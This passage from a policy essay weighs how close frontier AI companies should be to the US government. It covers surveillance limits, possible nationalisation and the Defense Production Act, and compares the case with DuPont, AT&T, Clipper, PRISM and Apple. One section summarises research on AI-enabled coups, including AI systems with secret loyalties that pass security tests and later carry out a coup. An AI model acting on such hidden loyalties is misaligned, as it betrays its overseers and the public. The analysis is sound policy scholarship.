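Amodei's main objection to "all lawful purposes" is that the law hasn't caught up with AI. In the statement that Stratechery reprints, he points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A data broker's records might show that a phone is at one address every night, at a certain church on Sundays and at a divorce lawyer's office one Tuesday afternoon. An analyst could piece together one person's life from such records, but no agency has enough analysts to do so for everyone.

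AI could remove that limit. Michael himself has said that an analyst who can review 1,000 satellite images might review 1 million with AI. A similar gain with purchased records would turn a slow way of investigating a few people into a way of watching a large part of the country, without anyone breaking the law.

Thompson shares this worry. He thinks many apparent safeguards existed only because surveillance used to take effort, and that the answer is new laws and stronger oversight rather than trust in an unelected company executive. This is a good answer to who should ultimately decide, but it doesn't address the years before Congress acts. Amodei says buying these records was still legal even though it had already drawn opposition from both parties.

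A supporter of government authority could reply that Congress knows about the purchases and has chosen to allow them. But Congress made that choice when officials could examine only a small part of what they bought. A contract could ban bulk analysis until Congress passed a law on it, which would leave the final decision with elected officials. The Pentagon could still reject this clause and buy from a company that didn't ask for it.

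### Could the government keep the talent?

A government that took over a frontier AI company would get its chips and model weights, but might not be able to make the next model. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has a few years of technical experience at such a company, argues that there is no fixed recipe for a frontier model and that a handful of researchers can determine whether a company leads or falls behind. Many of these researchers are already rich, and California law lets them move freely between employers. Meta offered researchers tens of millions of dollars to leave its rivals, but still hadn't caught up with those companies by early 2026.

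In jhallard's imagined takeover, officials first win access to a model that is out of date within months. They then force the company to remove the model's refusals. Some senior researchers resign, the others work less hard, and investors become nervous. When the company runs short of money, the government rescues it in return for board seats. Security clearances slow the work further, and officials end up in control of a company that has lost its lead.

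The claim that a takeover would drive researchers away is untested, because the US government has never taken over a frontier AI company. It also depends on researchers having somewhere better to go. If the government pressures only one company, its staff can join a rival, but if the same rules apply to every American company, they would have to leave the country or give up frontier research. A duty to report test results, unlike a takeover, would change little about most researchers' work.

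jhallard also gives a reason to doubt the whole objection. The companies are trying to automate their own research. A company that needs 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, while one run by 15 executives and a great many AI agents would be much easier. The government might only have to wait. But staff who can resign are also a check on bad orders, so the automation that made control easier would make abuse easier too.

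### Who is "the government"?

Any power given to the government goes to whoever is in office. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress hadn't passed the Defense Production Act to help him and Trump "extort American companies," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Republicans had called Biden's reporting rules under the same act "overreach," although Rozenshtein considers Hegseth's threat far more coercive.

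Both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence when using the Defense Production Act. Biden used it to invest in clean energy, over the objections of some members of Congress. In April 2026 Trump declared natural gas pipelines essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). By October the act's funds were going to energy projects that Republicans backed, including a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Each president used the act to support the kind of energy his party already favoured, and a president could interpret it just as flexibly when applying it to AI companies.

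Supporters of government authority reply that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, frames the issue as whether people still believe in democracy. This is a serious point, but elections work slowly. The Democrats' victory in November left Trump in charge of the departments that buy AI models and restrict their export. Courts can act faster, but only after someone has been harmed enough to sue.

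The democratic argument is much stronger for laws than for orders to a single company. A law that set the same limits on surveillance for every supplier would have the authority of Congress and would also bind the Pentagon. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write such rules, and thinks Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had done so.

Congress may at least narrow the Defense Production Act. Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a stopgap law extended the government's defence production powers that month, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). In April, a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill to renew the act for five years. The bill would allow priority orders only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, according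 to the Congressional Research Service. However, the president decides whether to declare a national emergency.

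## The case for keeping a distance

The president can declare an emergency, restrict exports and cancel contracts, and so already has a great deal of power over AI companies. People who favour distance would rather not add to it. They want officials to deal with the companies only through general laws, written orders and published contracts. The companies would still have to obey the law, but they wouldn't take informal requests from the White House.

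People who want AI companies to keep their distance from the executive branch worry mainly that officials could push a company to serve their politics, and that a slanted model would reach all its users at once. They also argue that AI that obeys every order could make it easier to seize power, and that rival countries may treat companies close to Washington as part of the American state.

### Pressure without a law

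Officials have wide discretion over contracts, export licences and permits. A company that depends on several of these will find it hard to refuse an official's request, even one that no law supports. So officials who want a company to serve their party or ideology may not need a new law, which their opponents could debate and a court could strike down.

Officials can pressure a company that depends on the government without threatening it. Suppose an official asks a company to drop a research project that embarrasses the president. Dropping it would cost the company $20 million. The company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that refusing would hold up a permit, and the delay would cost it $500 million. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of $50 million, so the company drops the project. If refusing also carried a 10 percent chance of losing a $300 million Pentagon contract, the expected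 cost would be $80 million. Each new tie adds to the expected cost of refusing, and a judge would have no order to overturn because the official only made a request.

Dean Ball, who drafted Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, made the best-known version of this argument in *Clawed*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He concedes that the administration "has a point" about Anthropic's contract. A supplier can reasonably warn that a fighter jet isn't certified above a certain altitude, but it probably shouldn't forbid the air force to fly there.

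Ball objects to the punishment because the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and written a purchasing rule against such terms. Instead, Hegseth said he would bar military contractors from any commercial relations with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have cut the company off from chips and cloud computing, though Ball doubts that Hegseth had the power to impose it. Ball sees no difference in principle between this and the military using the same threat to demand individuals' search records from Google.

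The best reply is that a company that keeps its distance escapes very few of these powers. A company with no government contracts still needs permits, and officials can still investigate it or restrict its exports. Anthropic had already lost its Pentagon contract when the export order took its two newest models off the market. Companies with close ties don't always obey the government, either. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ball cited reports that the NSA had kept using Anthropic's models and respected the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Courts can sometimes step in, too. A federal judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic because it appeared to be retaliation.

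This reply shows that keeping a distance from the executive branch isn't enough to protect a company. A company with fewer ties has less to lose by refusing the government, but protecting it would require limits on what officials may do in response.

### One change, every user

Officials who influenced a few AI companies could affect what a very large number of people read. A government that wanted friendlier newspapers once had to pressure hundreds of editors, some of whom would have reported it. Only a few companies run the most widely used AI models, mostly on computers they control, so a company that changes its model changes what all its customers get. The quickest way to change a model's answers is to edit the hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation. Retraining takes longer, but it leaves no short text that an employee could leak.

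The export order of June 2026 showed how quickly a decision in Washington can affect users. Ball said that people who used Fable had lost capability for the first time: "your AI literally became dumber in the last week." Users noticed because the model was gone. A political slant in a model's answers would be harder to notice, since each user sees only their own conversations. If a change raised the share of answers favouring the president's side of a dispute from 50 to 52 percent, then across 100 million conversations about that dispute, 2 million more answers would favour him, and hardly any users would be able to tell.

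A researcher could probably detect a small shift in slant between two versions of a model. Because everyone uses the same model, an outsider can put one question to the old version and the new one thousands of times. With 5,000 answers from each version, the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much it varies by chance) would be about one percentage point. A shift of two points would then be suspicious, and a larger sample could show with little effort whether it was real. Checking hundreds of newspapers for a coordinated slant would take far more work.

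This reply is good but limited, because the old version has to remain available and the researcher has to guess which topics to test. Users who learn of a slant can switch to another company, but that works only if officials haven't influenced that company too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties, within and across countries, to prevent extreme concentrations of power. Models that users can download also help, because the developer can't alter copies on other people's computers.

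Researchers can measure whether political pressure has already changed models' answers, but even if they found no effect, pressure could still change those answers later. A company's owner could also slant a model without any official asking.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

People who want to seize power illegally need others to help them. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take power without such helpers. They describe three mechanisms:

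1. Military or political leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. They could do this openly, in the name of efficiency, and would then no longer need human support.
2. The leaders of an AI project build systems with a secret loyalty to themselves. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the armed forces had deployed them.
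3. A few people in an AI project or the government get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They use these to gain power until they can stage a coup.

The argument for distance is that a leader with close ties to an AI company could get obedient AI to replace human staff, or exclusive access to the company's systems, with few people knowing. This would be harder if the government had to buy openly from several companies that were free to refuse.

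Replacing even some staff with AI could weaken a check on unlawful orders. Ball says Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, has shrunk missile-targeting teams from 2,000 people to 20. He cites this as a sign of how useful AI companies are to the state, but it also means that far fewer people are in a position to object. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 500 million for a team of 2,000 and 82 percent for a team of 20. These figures overstate the protection a large team provides, because real people influence one another and one refusal may not stop an operation, but it would still be harder to find 2,000 loyal people than 20.

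Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that no one yet knows how to make models refuse reliably, and that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training. This gives a company a strong reason to keep the weights to itself, even if it sells the government access to the model. But the Pentagon already worries about models refusing orders in the middle of an operation.

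*AI-Enabled Coups* itself provides the best reply to the coup argument. Distance would do little about secret loyalties, because company insiders are the ones who might build them into AI systems, and officials who never look inside the company are unlikely to find out. Davidson and colleagues recommend more government oversight of frontier AI projects, audits for secret loyalties, sharing the most capable systems among several parties, and buying AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Their work therefore supports keeping AI out of one leader's hands, but not leaving companies alone.

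### How rivals see the companies

People who favour distance argue that close ties make sabotage, or even war, more likely. Suppose China's leaders believe that an American company is about to build an AI system that could overpower their country. If the company works closely with the Pentagon, they may assume that the US government would control the system, and decide to stop the project before it succeeds.

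Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily give a country that much power. But they warn that fear of this alone could start a conflict, and ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use AI to threaten their survival.

In a simple model of the problem, the United States promises restraint, but a rival thinks there is a chance *p* that it will later turn aggressive. If an early conflict would do the rival harm *c* and being overpowered would do it harm *V*, the rival holds off only while *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If being overpowered is ten times as harmful as fighting early, the rival will tolerate up to a 10 percent chance of aggression.

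Distance could matter if it lowered the rival's estimate of *p*. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that Washington could take control of the company's AI, and a 30 percent chance that Washington would use the AI aggressively if it did. The combined chance is 15 percent, which is above the limit. If keeping a distance cut the chance of control to 25 percent, the combined chance would fall to 7.5 percent, and the rival would wait.

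But rival countries might not believe that a company is independent of the government. Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. They quote a 2025 dissertation by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities." If those researchers saw even a Go-playing system from a London company owned by Google's parent as American state power, a company may gain little by turning down a Pentagon contract.

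Americans might be just as suspicious of Chinese companies. CSET examined 338 suppliers of AI to China's military and found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership, but few officials in Washington would take this as proof that the companies are independent of the state. Chinese military researchers also have reason to see American models as military technology. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published in The Citizen as *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, found that these researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for China's defence.

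Patell and Guest suggest other ways to reassure rivals. The United States could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint, give Congress more say over first strikes, and have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. They think each measure would probably be too weak alone, but several together might help. The last would require companies and the government to cooperate more, so it fits poorly with keeping a distance.

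The argument is stronger for friendly countries, which have less reason to assume the worst and can choose whose AI to buy. Ball says the worry he heard most often abroad, especially in Europe, was that Americans would switch off the models when they got angry. He spent a lot of time telling people this wouldn't happen. Then the government imposed the June export order, giving about 90 minutes' notice by his account.

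### Testing in secret

Ball also warns against secret testing, such as the NSA's use of a classified benchmark under the June executive order. He fears that officials will end up restricting models that the public doesn't know exist. "Government monopolization of frontier AI," he told The Cognitive Revolution, "is potentially how we get very scary outcomes" for civil liberties. He said he would have this concern whoever was president.

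He also has a practical objection. He compares a society to a computer with many parallel processors, because universities, businesses, legislators and everyone else can all work on the problems a new model creates. By his estimate, about 20 people were improvising the administration's AI policy, and 15 of them didn't know much about AI. He doesn't blame them, since senior officials have many other things to do.

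Suppose testers find that a new model can break into a type of hospital network, and officials quietly ask the company to hold it back. A hospital engineer might know that a fix has been available for months, or that the same flaw exists in equipment the testers never considered, but nobody will think to ask her if the test is secret.

Secrecy has legitimate uses, though. A published list of the attacks a model can carry out would help criminals, and a test of what a model knows about nuclear weapons may have to use classified information. But officials could announce which models they had tested, what dangers they looked for and what they decided, while keeping the details of the attacks secret.

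"Monopolization" is also slightly misleading, because the developer would share the secret with the agencies. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the two had agreed on something that suited them both. Ball announced in the same interview that he was joining OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in releasing its models, so he isn't a neutral observer, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

### Who would hold the companies to account?

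The obvious objection to distance is that it leaves a few unelected executives in charge of a very powerful technology. Chronicles' *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI* complains that most commentary on the Anthropic dispute never explained why private companies should be allowed to build such AI at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) writes that the race between the companies isn't meaningfully regulated, so only money and physical limits constrain it.

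Ball also takes company power seriously. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most successful "conquerors" of the modern era are businesses rather than countries. His interviewer, Wiblin, reports that Ball worries about dangerous power imbalances if AI companies come to be worth $50 trillion each.

Defenders of distance reply that companies should still be subject to the law, but shouldn't depend on the president's favour. Legislatures can require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and courts can punish those that don't, without any official making a private request. Ball welcomes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois, and wants independent private bodies to check what companies do. He also warns against assuming that "democratic" control means government control.

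This answer works only if the laws exist. Ferguson notes that the federal government has resisted state efforts to regulate AI and left the matter to Congress. Ball himself wrote in *Clawed* that "passing a law" is increasingly a joke in America, and that people who want results look for another way. If he is right about Congress, companies that keep their distance from the executive branch may face little federal oversight for years. The objection is therefore strong for now, and those who favour distance particularly need legislation.

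### Fear of officials and fear of companies

Some people who want distance fear that government officials will force a company to slant its model. Others fear regulatory capture by the companies, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Both groups want fewer private dealings between companies and the government, but a remedy for one danger can make the other worse.

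| Measure | Effect on government pressure | Effect on capture by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow officials' power to punish a company | Reduces it | May increase it, since a weak regulator is easier to defy |
| Give regulators more technical experts | May increase it, since officials would know better what to demand | Reduces it, since they would rely less on the companies |
| Make officials wait before joining a company they regulated | Little effect | Reduces it |
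| Publish officials' requests and companies' lobbying | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Buy from several independent suppliers | Reduces it, unless officials press them all | Reduces it, unless they lobby together |

Making requests and lobbying public helps with both dangers because outsiders can then see who asked for what. For example, a public record of the negotiations over the June executive order would have shown whether the review period was shortened as a favour to the companies or to correct a mistake.

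Ball drafted the federal government's AI plan and then went to work for OpenAI, one of the companies it affects. That is a concern for people who fear capture. People who are more afraid of the government can see the move as good news, because OpenAI has hired a critic of government overreach who knows how the White House works.

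## How these ties differ from earlier dealings between technology firms and government

People who disagree about how close these ties should be cite different precedents. Buchanan and Collins, who want close cooperation, take the American railways as their model. People who want government authority tend to cite the atomic bomb, and people who want distance cite Apple's refusal to help the FBI unlock a phone. *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026), an essay on the technology news site Built In, mentions railways, steel, telecommunications and chips, and concludes that only the speed of AI is new.

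Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that every technology with both civilian and military uses comes under government authority, at least in national security, once it can change the balance of power between states. If he is right, AI companies can't keep their distance from government for long.

Earlier dealings between technology firms and government differed from one another in who paid for the research, who had the expertise, whether the government was the main customer, whether the public used the same product, and whether the firm could refuse.

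### The bomb and the steel mills

In autumn 1942 the Manhattan Project, the army's secret programme to build an atomic bomb, needed a company to make plutonium. General Leslie Groves asked the chemical company DuPont to take the job and said the outcome of the war might depend on its answer. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, some of the firm's best engineers spent a week reviewing the science, and the company judged regular production by 1945 unlikely. It took the job anyway, and accepted a fee of only one dollar because it feared being called a war profiteer again, as it had been after the First World War. The government got all the patents and covered any losses, and DuPont insisted on complete control of the work.

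DuPont also said it would leave the atomic weapons business after the war, and it did in 1946, although the secretary of war pleaded with its president to keep the company involved. So a company could refuse the government even over the atomic bomb. But the refusal did fairly little harm to the government, because the government owned the plant, the patents and the plutonium, and General Electric took over the running of the site. Anthropic, by contrast, kept control of its model after its dispute with the Pentagon.

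After World War II, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which gave a new civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel a bomb) and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Smaller research facilities could stay private, and the commission had to support private research and supply it with material in amounts too small for a weapon. Congress also kept the wartime secrecy. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of classification rules, the act created a legal category called "Restricted Data" for atomic information.

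The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the best precedent for government authority over frontier AI, partly because Congress drew a workable line. It left small laboratories alone and took control of plants above a certain capacity, much as a law today might cover only companies with a very large amount of computing power. However, the government had paid for the bomb and was its only customer, so Congress was mostly keeping what the government already had. Taking over a frontier AI company would mean taking it from its investors. Plutonium is also scarce and hard to make, while anyone who obtains model weights can copy them. Advanced chips are more like plutonium in this respect. Congress also loosened the strict regime in 1954, when it let private companies own reactors under licence.

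President Truman tried to take over most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War. The steel companies and their union couldn't agree on pay, and a strike threatened the supply of a material used in almost every weapon. A few hours before the strike was due, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of the mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government.

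Less than two months later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that Congress could authorise such a seizure but the president could not, even as commander in chief. In 1947, Congress had considered seizure as a remedy for strikes and rejected it.

Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, protects AI companies less than opponents of nationalisation might hope. Truman lost because he acted without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act let him requisition property, but he did not use its procedure, which his lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." Congress has since let that power expire, so an outright seizure would be even harder to defend now. But laws on export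 controls and military purchasing let a president act against a company without seizing it. The company would then have to argue that he had misused a power Congress gave him, which is harder than arguing, as the steel companies did, that he had no such power.

A government can also take over a steel mill more easily than an AI company, because the mill can keep making the same steel without researchers.

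### A monopoly with friends in the Pentagon

AT&T ran most of the American telephone network for much of the twentieth century, as a monopoly with regulated prices. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947. Telephone customers paid for much of its research through their bills, though the military was also an important customer. In 1949, at Truman's request, AT&T agreed to run Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, without profit, and it did so until 1993.

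In 1949, the Justice Department sued AT&T to make it give up its manufacturing arm. The Pentagon, which relied on that arm, pressed for a settlement that would keep the company intact. Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept its factories but had to stay out of most other businesses and license its existing patents to American firms for free.

Supporters of close cooperation can point out that under this arrangement AT&T kept a protected market, the military got a first-rate research partner, and other firms got the patents. People who worry about regulatory capture can cite the Pentagon's lobbying of the Justice Department on behalf of its supplier. The Pentagon lobbied again in 1981, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted the government to drop a later antitrust suit. That time the Justice Department went ahead with the suit, and the company broke up in 1984.

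AT&T had little competition and regulators decided how much it could earn, whereas frontier AI companies compete hard and no regulator sets their prices. The Pentagon can therefore use one AI company's offer to bargain with another, which it could hardly do with AT&T. But officials have no regular procedure for asking AI companies to give the public something in return for government help.

### Three fights over private communications

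In April 1993 the Clinton White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. The NSA designed the chip's secret cipher. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. AT&T agreed to put the chip in its new telephone encryption device.

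Nobody had to buy the government's Clipper chip, and hardly anyone except the government did. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at Bell Labs, found a way to use the chip's encryption while locking the government out. The chip attached to each call a block of data that investigators needed to find the key, and it checked this block with a 16-bit code. One random block in 65,536 would pass the check, so a computer could try random blocks until it found one that the chip accepted but that was useless to investigators. The government gave up on the chip within a few years, and by 2000 it had also relaxed most limits on exporting encryption.

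The Clipper chip is the best precedent for the view that governments can't control a technology anyone can copy. It applies well to models that users can download and run themselves, but poorly to the most capable models. A good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model needs a huge data centre, which officials can easily find.

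Companies found it much harder to refuse to take part in the PRISM programme. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showed that the agency was collecting users' communications from Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, Apple and others. The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers and said they only obeyed legal orders. Yahoo had challenged earlier orders before a secret court in 2008. It lost, and complied after the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. For years it wasn't allowed to tell its users about any of this.

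The companies became less cooperative once the public knew about the surveillance. Several sued for the right to publish how many surveillance orders they received, and a settlement in January 2014 let them publish rough ranges. After reports that the NSA had also tapped the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, both companies moved to encrypt that traffic.

People who favour distance between AI companies and the government see PRISM as a warning about secret dealings. Supporters of government authority can reply that Congress had passed the law and judges oversaw the programme. But the orders were for users' data and didn't change the companies' products. An AI company that stores its users' conversations could receive similar orders, but PRISM is little guide to what would happen if officials wanted a model to answer differently.

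In February 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to change its product. A California judge ordered the company to help open an iPhone used by one of two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The FBI feared that the phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, so it wanted Apple to write software that removed the limit. Ten random guesses at a four-digit passcode have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but without the limit the FBI could try all 10,000 combinations.

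Apple refused, arguing that such software would put every iPhone at risk and that the government would ask for it again. The day before the hearing, the government said it might have found another way in, and it dropped the case a week later. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had meanwhile rejected a similar request in a drug case. No higher court decided whether the government could make a company weaken its own product.

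An order to retrain Claude would raise much the same question. But Apple was protecting its customers from the government, while Anthropic was limiting what the government could do as a customer. Another difference is that the FBI only needed to open one phone once, which an outside firm could do. The Pentagon wants a service that keeps running and improving, so a break-in wouldn't help it much.

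### Leaving a military contract

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon's Project Maven identify objects in drone footage. When employees found out, thousands signed a letter saying the company shouldn't be in the business of war, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google announced it wouldn't renew its Maven contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

Some officials and politicians criticised Google, but the Pentagon didn't label it a security risk, and other companies took over the work. This suggests that a company can turn down military work without a crisis, provided the government has other suppliers, and that employees can be a stronger check than executives. That check did not last at Google, which dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and was supplying Gemini to the Pentagon by the end of that year.

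Google had a small, experimental contract and left when it expired. Anthropic's model was already running on classified systems when the Pentagon demanded new terms. A supplier that leaves early in a project is much easier to replace than one whose product soldiers already use.

### Pressure on speech

Officials sometimes pressure private companies to do things they haven't legally required, a practice lawyers call jawboning. The Supreme Court decided two jawboning cases in 2024, with different outcomes.

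In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association sued Maria Vullo, New York's former financial regulator. The NRA alleged that after a school shooting in 2018 she privately offered Lloyd's, the insurance market, leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if the allegation was true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their regulatory powers to punish its views through a third party. In 2025, however, an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages.

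In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sued, claiming that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Supreme Court ruled against them by six to three without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. It held that they couldn't seek an order against the officials because they hadn't shown that government pressure was likely to harm them again. The platforms had their own reasons for removing many posts, and had started removing them before some of their contacts with officials.

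*Vullo* is encouraging for AI companies because a company that officials punish for its views can identify the threat and the loss. *Murthy* is unfavorable to the companies' users, who would find it even harder than the plaintiffs in that case to prove that an official's call had affected them.

The comparison with social media is also limited, because a platform mostly decides which of its users' posts to show, while an AI model writes the answer itself. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects that answer, or whose speech it would be.

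### The cases side by side

| Case | Who paid for the research? | Who had the expertise? | Was the government the main customer? | Did the public use the same product? | Could the firm refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont and the atomic bomb | The government | Project scientists for the reactor, DuPont for the plants | Yes, the only one | No | Yes, and it later left |
| AT&T and Bell Labs | Mostly telephone customers | AT&T | No | Yes, for telephones | Partly, but it needed officials' consent to stay a monopoly |
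| Steel, 1952 | The companies | The companies and their workers | No | Yes | Yes, once the Court had ruled |
| Clipper chip | The government | The NSA, then outside researchers too | Yes | It could, but hardly anyone did | Yes |
| PRISM | The companies | The companies for the services, the NSA for the spying | No | Yes | Only by going to a secret court |
| Apple, 2016 | Apple | Apple and at least one outside firm | No | Yes | Unsettled |
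| Google and Project Maven | Google for the basic tools | Google | Yes, for this project | Partly | Yes |
| Social media | The companies | The companies | No | Yes | Yes in law, less easily in practice |
| Frontier AI | Mostly private investors and technology companies | Mostly the companies | No | Largely | Sometimes, at a high price |

Frontier AI has more in common with the iPhone and AT&T than with the atomic bomb. The bomb is the precedent people cite most often for a government takeover, though it looks like the least similar case. But none of the firms in the earlier cases sold the public a product that could both write people's letters and help the military choose targets.

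Government contracts matter less to AI companies than their size might suggest. Grogan puts Anthropic's yearly revenue at about $9 billion by the end of 2025, so the $200 million Pentagon contract it lost equaled about 2 percent of one year's revenue. Threatening to cancel it was unlikely to change the company's position. That may help explain why officials turned to the supply chain designation, which could have scared off other customers.

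### Who pays for research now

In 1964 the federal government paid for 67 percent of American research and development and business paid for 31 percent. By 2022 the federal share had fallen to 18 percent and the business share had risen to 75 percent, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from the government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

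Federal funding for research and development nearly doubled after inflation between 1964 and 2024, while business funding grew about sixteenfold, according to newer figures in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Companies carried out 57 percent of federally funded research and development in 1964, but only 19 percent in 2024. So fewer firms now depend on the federal government to pay their engineers, and officials have less say over what those engineers build.

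Basic research, which seeks new knowledge rather than a particular product, is a partial exception. The federal government paid for an average of 70 percent of it in the 1960s, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows research policy. By 2024 its share had fallen to 40.6 percent, though it was still the largest funder, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. AI companies built on decades of this work, so the public paid for some of the research behind their models.

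The gap between private and federal spending is much wider in AI. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That was more than the federal government spent on all research and development in 2024, about $186 billion by NCSES's figures. From 2013 to 2024, private investment in American AI companies totaled about $471 billion, roughly 23 times the approximately $20.5 billion in federal grants, contracts and similar agreements for AI.

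These figures don't measure quite the same thing. Investment also pays for buildings, advertising and running models for customers. The private total leaves out what companies such as Google spend from their own profits, and the federal total comes from public records, which don't show classified projects. But classified spending would have to be enormous to close a gap that large.

AI expertise seems to have moved to industry along with the money. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13 percent in 2017–18 to 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, while government's share fell from 35 to 10 percent. Witness lists are a rough measure of expertise, since members of Congress may invite companies for political reasons. Still, the Manhattan Project employed many of the country's best physicists, and no government AI project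 comes close to that today.

### Does the state always take control?

Grogan thinks AI will follow the same path as nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. Nuclear weapons fit his claim well, but cryptography, which he calls the closest precedent for AI, does not.

He concedes that the government "lost the Crypto Wars", but says it first established the principle that the state's access to a technology is non-negotiable, even when private companies hold it. The history doesn't support this. Clipper was voluntary, and Congress never required companies to give the government their encryption keys. In 1994 Congress did require telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap, but it didn't require them to decrypt messages when they had no key. The FBI had a chance to establish the principle in its case against Apple, but it dropped the case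 before a ruling.

The claim also depends on what "authority" means. If an export rule or a purchasing standard counts, almost every advanced technology is under state authority, including jet engines and microchips. The claim would then be true whether AI companies were close to the government or distant from it. If authority means that the government owns the technology or decides what its makers may do with it, nuclear weapons qualify but encryption doesn't. Telephones and rockets fall in between, since private companies run them under licence.

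Grogan writes that his argument doesn't depend on how Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon ends, because the government's power grows if the company loses and the same conflict will return if it wins. But if the argument fits either result, neither would support it. The result in *Youngstown* mattered because the steel companies got their mills back, and presidents have since had to look for a law before seizing an industry.

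His explanation of why governments dislike depending on a supplier is stronger. His solution is open-weight models, which anyone can download. An agency could run one on its own computers and train it on secret data without asking the developer's permission. This would have solved part of the Pentagon's problem with Anthropic. However, it would make the government independent of a company without giving it authority over the technology, because a foreign government could download the same model. The agency would also have no claim on the developer's next model, which might be much better.

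### What is new

The government could have ended the Manhattan Project by cutting off its money, but frontier AI companies are privately funded, so to stop one, officials would have to use legal powers against it or persuade its investors to leave. These companies also have to answer to shareholders, who may want government contracts one year and worry about angry customers the next.

AI also mixes rules on government purchasing with rules on government interference in speech, which were easier to keep apart when the products were steel and plutonium. The Pentagon is making a purchasing decision when it tells a supplier to remove a model's refusals, but officials may be violating the First Amendment if they tell the same supplier what its model should say about an election. Because one company trains both the military's model and the public's, often starting from the same weights, a change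 made for one customer could affect everyone else.

The government now buys from the AI companies, oversees them and promotes them. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of roles. From 1954 it made material for nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that it was too supportive of the industry to regulate it properly, and Congress split it up in 1974. The earlier arrangement differed in that the power companies' reactors produced only electricity, and Congress had written the commission's duties into law.

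The executive branch has taken on its roles in AI mostly by presidential order, and several of those roles belong to the Commerce Department. The department tests new models through CAISI and issued the export order of June 2026. Under a 2025 order that Stanford HAI describes, it also chooses packages of American AI technology to promote abroad and helps them get diplomatic and financial support.

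## Does early access to models give the government knowledge or control?

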